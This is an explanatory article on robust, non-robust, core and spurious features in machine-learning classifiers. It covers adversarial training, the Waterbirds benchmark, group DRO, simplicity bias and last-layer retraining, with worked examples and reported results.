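# Robust and spurious features: how a model can be robust on features it should not use

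## What robust, non-robust, core and spurious features are

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In machine learning, engineers build a classifier by giving a model many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. This procedure does not specify whether the model should use the properties of the input that make a label correct or others that merely accompanied that label in the examples.

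Robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when its input changes. Testers usually measure it by altering inputs slightly and counting the answers that stay correct. The count is the same whether the model uses a property that defines the task and withstands the alteration, or an accompanying property that the alteration does not affect.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into land birds and water birds. For a sparrow over a lake, its answer should stay "land bird" if a little camera noise is added or a forest replaces the lake, but should change to "water bird" if a gull replaces the sparrow. If camera noise changes the answer to "water bird", this is a sensitivity failure, meaning that the answer changes although the right answer has not. An invariance failure occurs when the answer stays the same although the right answer has changed, as when the classifier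 still answers "land bird" for the gull.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines sensitivity and invariance adversarial examples. Let $C$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{O}$ an oracle that returns the true label (in practice, a panel of people), and $x$ an input that $C$ labels correctly. A sensitivity adversarial example is an input $x^*$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for which $C(x^*) \neq C(x)$. An invariance adversarial example is an input $x^*$ within the same distance for which $C(x^*) = C(x)$ but $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$. The definition of a sensitivity example omits the oracle, on the assumption that no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ alters the true label. Where that assumption is false, a perfectly robust classifier must mislabel the inputs whose true label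 has changed, because it gives the same answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

### Useful features and robust features

Which failures a classifier commits depends on the features it uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers. The amount of blue in the lower half of a picture is a feature, and so is a measure of how webbed the feet look. They rescale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and write the label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ (here, water bird and land bird). A feature is ρ-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

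$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho,$$

that is, if label times feature averages at least ρ over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The product is positive on inputs where the feature points to the right label and negative where it points to the wrong one.

Now let an attacker alter each input, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes the attacker may make to $x$. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

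$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} f(x+\delta)\, y\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

where the average again runs over $\mathcal{D}$. The infimum picks out, input by input, the permitted change that damages the feature most. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive ρ but satisfies this inequality for no $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps on ordinary inputs, and an attacker can turn it against the label.

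Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature is +1 for water scenery and −1 for land, and that the scenery matches the bird in 90% of pictures. The feature's usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted changes can shift its value by at most 0.3, its worst-case average is 0.5, so it is robust. Another feature depends on the fine texture of the plumage and matches the label in 95% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9. But faint pixel changes can shift its value by 1.5, which makes its worst-case average −0.6. The plumage feature is therefore more useful but less robust than the scenery feature, and neither formula accounts for which feature belongs to the bird.

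Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them. For example, a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one could count as a useful non-robust feature. They rule out such combinations experimentally, by training on images whose labels look wrong to people.

### Norms and budgets

The set $\Delta(x)$ usually contains every change up to a fixed size, the perturbation budget ε. The norm is the rule for measuring that size. For example, a picture of three pixels might have brightnesses (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding (0.2, 0.2, 0.1) brightens all three pixels, while adding (0.3, 0, 0) brightens only one. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares. It is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3 for the spread-out change and also 0.3 for the concentrated one. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change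 to any single pixel, so it is 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the set therefore includes only the spread-out change, but with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 it includes both. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists the ℓ0 norm in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This norm is the number of altered pixels, here three and one.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms differ more in larger pictures. In a picture with 10,000 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change every pixel by 0.01, which is imperceptible, and the whole change has an ℓ2 length of 1. An ℓ2 budget of 1 would also let the attacker turn one pixel from black to white.

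None of these norms measures how much a change alters an input's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19, but random noise of the same length is imperceptible. They also prove that constructing a distance under which inputs with the same true label are always closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

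### Ordinary and adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside this formula. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that the budget allows:

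$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model. Adversarial training approximates it by computing how the loss responds to each pixel of a training picture, nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and bringing the picture back within the budget if it has gone over. After several such rounds, the model trains on the altered picture with its original label. If training drove the maximum loss close to zero, no permitted change could flip an answer. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences against such attacks and gives reduced accuracy as its main limitation.

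If the classifier in the invented example could use only one feature, ordinary training would select the plumage, at 0.9 against 0.8 for the scenery. Adversarial training would select the scenery, at 0.5 against −0.6 for the plumage, so the defence would make the classifier rely on the lake instead of the bird. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, the ordinary loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. The adversarial loss does, but it does not distinguish between the bird and its surroundings.

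### Core and spurious features

What separates the plumage from the lake is their relation to the task. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, express that relation through conditional independence. They split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part that satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in deployment}.$$

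During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but in actual use it adds none. Suppose the sparrow is blurred, and its outline alone leaves a 70% chance that it is a land bird. Few land birds appear over water in the training pictures, so the lake lowers the chance to 40%. In actual use, birds turn up anywhere, so the lake should leave the chance at 70%, but a model that learned the training relation will still lower it. This reliance on the spurious part is called shortcut learning.

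Their own example comes from optimisation, where a model predicts which of two search algorithms will do better on a given problem. The algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without reordering them provably doesn't change the correct prediction. A model with all the usual features reached an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems (1 would be perfect prediction) but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both, so it did worse than the first model on the original problems and better on the stretched ones.

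*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) assumes that the label is already independent of the spurious features, given the core features, in the training data. Once the bird is fully known, the lake then adds no information about the label, so a model that uses the lake must do so for some other reason, such as an attacker's interference with the bird.

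This difference matters for Waterbirds, the standard test case, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds. The bird's shape determines the label, so once the shape is known, the background adds no information about the label, in training or anywhere else. Read literally, the condition of Tanaka and colleagues would therefore not count the background as spurious. Yet classifiers use it, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) stress in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their definition avoids this problem by starting from the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across every distribution the model might face. The features that classifier uses are invariant (another word for core), and the rest are spurious. Which features count as spurious then depends on which distributions are included.

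A core feature determines the right answer for the intended task. A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it. Telling them apart takes human judgement, because it depends on which task is intended. Singla and Feizi (2021) ran into this in *Salient ImageNet* when they asked online workers to sort visual attributes. They first described a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the label, and workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi then redefined core attributes as those that are always part of the object.

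### Why researchers disagree about shortcuts

Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious", but machine learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causal definitions. In 44% of the papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it failed to generalise to new data, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it was harmful, and in 18% because it was unlike human reasoning, with some papers in several groups. A correlation can be spurious in the statisticians' sense and still be stable and useful for prediction. For example, tidal range predicts how bright the night is because the moon drives both. Bell and Wang also object that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely state which new data they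 mean, and no correlation holds across every possible distribution.

"Shortcut" has no settled definition either. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats it as largely a synonym of "spurious", except that "spurious" emphasizes accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" emphasizes features that a model picks up easily. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) found that people generally use both words informally. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, sort existing usage into three traditions, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data change, a feature without a causal link to the label, or a feature that is adversarially brittle. The third definition fits the lake behind the sparrow poorly, because it excludes spurious features that withstand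 attack.

Their own definition makes a feature a shortcut only relative to a second feature and for a particular model. The scenery's score comes from pairs of pictures with different scenery and the same kind of bird, and the bird's score comes from pairs with different kinds of bird and the same scenery. Each pair gets 1 if the model gives both pictures the same answer and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the true labels agree. A feature's score is the average over its pairs. A model that uses only the scenery averages 0 − 1 = −1 on the scenery pairs and 1 − 0 = +1 on the bird pairs. The scenery has the lower score, so it is a shortcut relative to the bird, and half the gap, here 1, is the model's shortcut bias. A model that uses only the bird scores 0 on both sets, so for that model the scenery is not a shortcut.

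Of the two definitions from 2026, Tanaka and colleagues' compares two distributions without referring to a model, while Li and colleagues' examines one model and needs no second distribution. An example in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) supports including the model. Every even digit in a training set has a white patch in the bottom left corner, and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A network that processes image patches without regard to their position cannot use this difference, so the white patch does it no harm. A network sensitive to position learns to use the difference and fails once the white patches move. The drawback of the model-relative definition is its breadth. Li and colleagues prove that, for a task with a core feature, any classifier that is right on some inputs and wrong on others has a shortcut under their definition.

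### The four combinations

Robustness describes how a feature behaves under a stated set of changes, and being core describes its relation to the task. The two properties vary independently:

| | Robust within the budget | Non-robust within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | The shape of a bird that fills the frame, under faint pixel noise | A tiny bird in a wide landscape, which a small ℓ2 change can hide |
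| **Spurious** | The number of bright pixels in a handwritten digit, where it happens to go with "8" | A faint camera pattern shared by one class of pictures, which equally faint noise can reverse |

The tiny bird and the bright pixels are both based on points that Tramèr and colleagues make. They observe that in any collection of images with small objects, a change of small ℓ2 length is enough to cover the object. The bright-pixel example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The number of pixels above half brightness presumably reveals little about whether a digit in general is an 8, but it predicts the 8s in MNIST fairly well. It remains predictive after ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a shift of 0.4 does not move them past half brightness.

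A larger budget can make a robust feature non-robust, but it cannot make a core feature spurious or a spurious feature core. In a toy task by the same researchers, the input $x_1$ is +½ or −½, and its sign defines the true label. A second input, $x_2$, is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the label in general, but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up training data. With an ℓ∞ budget just under 0.5, an attacker cannot flip the sign of either input. With a budget of 0.99, the attacker can flip $x_1$ but not $x_2$, so a classifier that reads only $x_2$ gets a nearly perfect robustness score. Yet whenever the attacker flips $x_1$, the true label changes and the classifier's answer does not.

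Robustness scores count reliance on any robust feature as success, whether the feature is core or spurious. Reliance on a robust but spurious feature keeps counting as success until the feature's correlation with the label breaks, and nothing in the score indicates beforehand that it will.

### The paired test

A test that separates the rows needs two kinds of edit, one that keeps the right answer the same and one that changes it. Niu and Bansal (2018) built an early version for dialogue models in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits preserve the input's meaning and expose over-sensitivity, while their "Should-Change" edits subtly alter the meaning and expose over-stability.

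An example with 100 pictures of land birds over land and three imaginary classifiers shows why one edit is not enough. The first classifier outputs "land bird" for every input, the second uses only the scenery, and the third uses only the bird. The table gives the number of outputs that change under each edit.

| Classifier | Faint noise (right answer stays) | Water pasted in behind (right answer stays) | Water bird pasted in (right answer changes) |
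|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads only the scenery | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reads only the bird | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The classifier that ignores its input passes both tests in which the edit preserves the answer. It fails only the test in which a water bird is pasted in. The classifier that relies on scenery also passes the noise test, which is the most similar of the tests to an ordinary robustness evaluation.

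Later work applies the same design to other systems. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edits logic problems for language models and uses a solver to check whether each edit changes the answer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the score changes when a caption is reworded without changing its meaning, and how often a caption with a wrong object, colour or number scores below the correct one. A model that gave every caption the same score would show no change on the first measure but would fail the second.

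An accuracy check would catch the classifier that ignores its input, since it gets only half of a balanced test set right, but not a model that handles ordinary inputs well and ignores one kind of edit. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, produced this failure in networks that find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all its points with the lowest total weight. Attaching a new piece to the graph by a single link cannot change which original links belong to the tree, but attaching it by two links can, because they close a loop and the tree leaves out the loop's highest-weight link.

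Dong and Qin trained a network to keep its answer when a piece is attached to the graph by one link. On small graphs, unwanted changes fell from 2.91% of test pairs to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method, and accuracy on unedited graphs hardly changed. But the network also responded less often to pieces attached by two links, which were chosen so that the right answer did change. Its response rate on these fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Dong and Qin also tried a different answer-changing edit, lowering the price of one link inside the original graph. The response rate for that edit stayed near 99.5%, so a tester who had used it instead would have reported better invariance with no loss of response. To detect the loss, the answer-changing edit has to resemble the edits that the model learned to ignore. Running the conventionally trained network separately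 on each self-contained block of the graph removed every observed violation and kept both response rates at their earlier levels, so the task itself did not force the loss.

Even a well-matched edit can miss errors, and *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out which ones for models that read numbers off charts. Suppose a model doubles every value, so that it reads a bar of 20 as 40. Redrawing the chart in new colours leaves the answer at 40, so the model passes a stability test. Tripling the data also misses the error, since the answer becomes 120, exactly three times the old one. Adding 10 to the data exposes it, because the answer should rise from 40 to 50 but rises to 60. For a model that always adds 5, tripling exposes the error and adding 10 misses it. An edit misses an error exactly when making the error and then applying the expected change gives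 the same result as applying the change and then making the error. One multiplying edit and one adding edit together catch every error that consists of scaling, shifting or both. Swapping two labels can also miss errors, because a model that always confuses A with B passes a test that swaps A and B. On 150 charts with six labels, rotating all the labels flagged 44.0% of cases, while swapping two of them flagged 5.3%.

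## Waterbirds: why networks learn the background and how far this can be undone

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from two existing collections, one of bird photographs with each bird's outline marked and one of landscapes. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird. Then they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto an ocean or lake, or onto a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background, which gives four groups of very different sizes:

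| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) right, but it would get the other 240, which make up two of the groups, all wrong. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report both average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

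A ResNet-50, a standard image network, was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% in the worst group, where random guessing would give 50%. Someone who tested only its average accuracy on new images from the same mixture would have missed this weakness.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

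Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but its maximum runs over groups of images and not over changes to pixels. The algorithm works as follows:

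1. Give each group a weight $q_g$, for example 0.25 for each of the four, so that the weights sum to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, pick an image from it, and compute the model's loss $L$ on that image.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q L}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
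5. Return to step 2.

Suppose $\eta_q$ is 0.1 and the model has a loss of 2 on a waterbird on land. That group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.305. Rescaling then brings it to 0.289 and the other three to 0.237. Groups with high losses keep gaining weight, so they have more and more influence on the updates to the model's parameters.

With default settings, this helped much less than Sagawa and colleagues wanted. A large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the algorithm has nothing to correct. This had happened to the ordinary network, which reached 100% accuracy on the worst group's training images but 60.0% on its test images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a much stronger penalty on large parameters to stop the networks from fitting every training image.

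| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, default penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty made ordinary training far worse for the smallest group. A network that cannot fit every image can fail on the 56 images in this group with little effect on its average loss. The same penalty helped under group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. The size adjustment in the last row adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by validation. It compensates for small groups being easier to memorise. With $C = 2$, the value that did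 best, it adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already suspect that the network is using the background. A roughly correct guess can be enough. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels and instead supplied "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

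### Why training favours the background

Networks learn the background partly because it matches the bird type in 95% of the training images, and a large network can memorise the exceptions one by one. But the background's reliability can't be the full explanation, because networks also strongly prefer some features over others that are equally reliable.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which many features each fully determine the label and differ only in how simple they are. They measured simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes. In a linear feature, one class has values above 0.1 and the other below −0.1, so one cut separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands, which takes four cuts. One dataset had a single linear feature and 49 of these slab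 features.

To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroys its relation to the label. Shuffling the one linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once changed neither its accuracy nor the distribution of its scores. The network could learn the slabs, since it reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear feature was missing. Having 249 slab features instead of 49 made no difference.

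Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They placed handwritten 0s above photographs of cars and handwritten 1s above photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle entirely, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while every slab feature gave 100%. Networks of several sizes used only the linear feature and scored about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings did not change this. So this reliance can lower accuracy on ordinary test data too.

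If spurious features tend to be simple, as Shah and colleagues hypothesise, these results account for the background. They also explain why such failures come without warning. Scrambling the complex features leaves the network's scores as they were, so a monitor that watches those scores for signs of unfamiliar input would detect nothing. Two common remedies failed as well. Groups of networks that vote, and networks trained against attack, combined several simple features where these were available but went on ignoring the complex ones. (On ImageNet, Moayeri and colleagues found that training against attack can even increase reliance on the background.)

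Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had used semi-synthetic images like these because they lacked a general definition of a feature, and features are easier to define in such images. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can hurt some groups even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, merely because those groups are more complex for the model.

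### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Experiments like these don't show how the simple feature displaces the other during training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, in a small convolutional network, gradient descent learns the spurious feature rapidly while making almost no progress on the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze the competition between the two features from the first training step to the final error rates. Their network is trained with standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples.

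In their setting, an input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, which correspond to the waterbirds on land. The remaining numbers are random noise. The network has two layers, and each of its neurons computes $a\cdot\max(0, w\cdot x)$. Training adjusts both the weights $w$ and the output weight $a$.

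The theorem concerns a very strong correlation, where λ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows. Under some further conditions on the network's size and the training settings, and for a large constant $C$, the network ends up with

$$\text{accuracy where } x_3 = y \;\ge\; 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where } x_3 \ne y \;\le\; d^{-C},$$

with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$. For large $d$ it is almost always right when the shortcut holds and almost always wrong when it fails. It also reaches this state after an amount of training that would have been enough to learn XOR had $x_3$ been absent, so a lack of data isn't the explanation.

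The proof tracks two parts of each neuron's weights: $w_{\text{sp}}$, the weight on $x_3$, and $w_{\text{sig}}$, the part that points towards the XOR pattern. At first the network's outputs are close to zero, and all examples pull on the weights about equally. After a very short initial period, $w_{\text{sp}}$ has the same sign as $a$ in every neuron, and from then on it follows

$$w_{\text{sp}}^{(t+1)} - w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)} \;\asymp\; \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(a)\left(|w_{\text{sp}}^{(t)}| + \theta\right),$$

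where η is the learning rate, θ is the scale of the initial weights, and ≍ means equal up to a constant factor. Each step adds an amount proportional to the present size, which makes the growth exponential. The XOR part also grows in proportion to its size, but the extra push corresponding to θ is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ that is a factor of 100. Nothing blocks the XOR part at this stage, and it simply has a much smaller head start.

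Later in training, the shortcut $x_3$ begins to actively suppress the learning of XOR, and this suppression strengthens as the shortcut grows. Each example changes the weights in proportion to how badly the network handles it, so the majority, which $x_3$ already gets right, soon has almost no effect. Each exception still has a large effect, but there are too few of them to matter. A large weight on $x_3$ also mostly determines whether a neuron switches on, so changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ makes little difference to the neuron, and training gets little information about their combination.

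The assumption about λ matters because, during the second stage, $w_{\text{sp}}$ grows in proportion to $1 - \lambda - \psi(\bar\gamma)$, where $\bar\gamma$ measures how confidently the network follows $x_3$ and ψ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-u})$. As confidence rises, $\psi(\bar\gamma)$ approaches 1. If λ stays fixed, the expression eventually reaches zero and can turn negative, in which case the shortcut's weight shrinks and the network can learn XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw both outcomes in simulations with $d = 100$. In a run with 10% exceptions, the shortcut dominated and the XOR part stayed small. With a large enough share of exceptions, several neurons learned XOR partway through training, while others kept the shortcut.

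For that milder case they offer only an idealised calculation with one neuron, where the XOR part grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions, as in Waterbirds, and 0.09 with 1%. In this calculation the XOR part always catches up eventually, but it takes much longer when exceptions are rare. None of this has been proved for photographs, and a network pretrained on ImageNet doesn't start from small random weights.

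### Retraining the last layer

A network trained on Waterbirds can rely on the background and still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of the dataset in which background and bird matched to different degrees. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on images of the same kinds of birds against plain grey.

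| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third row is the surprising one because that network never saw a counterexample to the background in training and got most of the worst group wrong, yet with the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. It had learned the bird's features, but the background outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

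If the two contributions add up, changing their weights may be enough. The earlier layers of an image network turn the picture into a list of numbers, its learned features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them for each class. In their method, deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network in the ordinary way and then discard the last layer. They compute the learned features for a small set of held-out images with equally many from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. They then fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression, with a penalty that lets the regression drop irrelevant ones. To use more of the held-out images, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

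On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the CelebA hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gain was smaller on MultiNLI, where a language model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another and words like "never" serve as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, below group DRO's 77.7%.

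One might still suspect that group DRO learns better features as well as better weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, checked by giving both kinds of network a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. Afterwards it was 91.1% and 90.0%. The advantage of group DRO had been almost entirely in the last layer, and the pattern was similar on the other datasets they tried. (The starting figure for ordinary training varies from 60% to 75% between these papers, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little.)

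### Where retraining falls short

Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer, and got 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. When they trained the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer, accuracy rose only to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the same bird species as classes, accuracy was 94% without this extra training and 94.3% with it. Networks that started from random weights did poorly. So the pretrained networks had mostly learned the bird features before any training on Waterbirds, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

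Kirichenko and colleagues did find core features in networks without this inheritance. They trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit on top as the shortcut and a second image below as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, training a new last layer recovered the core feature almost completely. When it matched in every image, the networks scored zero in the worst group. The core feature was still recoverable if the lower image was a second digit or an item of clothing, but recovery was weak for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. The two sets of results are compatible because Shah and colleagues had tested only the perfect correlation.

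The proof about XOR gives a reason to expect failure under those conditions. In its extreme case, the XOR part of the weights barely grows from its random starting value, which would leave little XOR information for a new last layer to use. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not test retraining, but they describe its premise, that the network learns both features and only weights them badly, as a strong condition that still lacks theoretical justification.

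There are practical limits too. Even the best features may not be good enough. On satellite photographs from different world regions, the best retrained network of Izmailov and colleagues was right only 50.6% of the time in the worst region, though this beat the previous record of 47.6%. The method also needs a held-out set in which the spurious correlation is absent, so in its standard form somebody has to identify and label the spurious feature. This takes far fewer labels than group DRO, but it doesn't help with spurious features that nobody has noticed.

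### The cost of removing a spurious feature

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature, such as a misleading background, from every picture can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the answer exactly and the spurious feature adds no information.

Khani and Liang's simplest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, for some number $\alpha$. There is one training example, with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many models fit this example, and they assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple linear problems. Without $s$, that model is $2z_1$, with a sum of 4. With $s$, it is $z_1 + s$, with a sum of 2. So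 another reason models learn spurious features is that these features let them fit the data with smaller weights.

The two models differ in the weight they give $z_2$, which the training example provides no information about. The true weight is 2. The model without $s$ gives it a weight of 0, and the model with $s$ gives it a weight of α, because it computes $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If α is 2, the model with $s$ is exactly right and removing $s$ creates an error. If α is −2, the model with $s$ is off by 4, and removing $s$ halves the error. Which case applies depends on how the features relate in directions that the training data don't cover. Khani and Liang prove that even a balanced dataset, in which the spurious feature and the target are independent, is not enough to determine which case applies.

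They found similar effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 labelled celebrity photographs to detect whether a person wore lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
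| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

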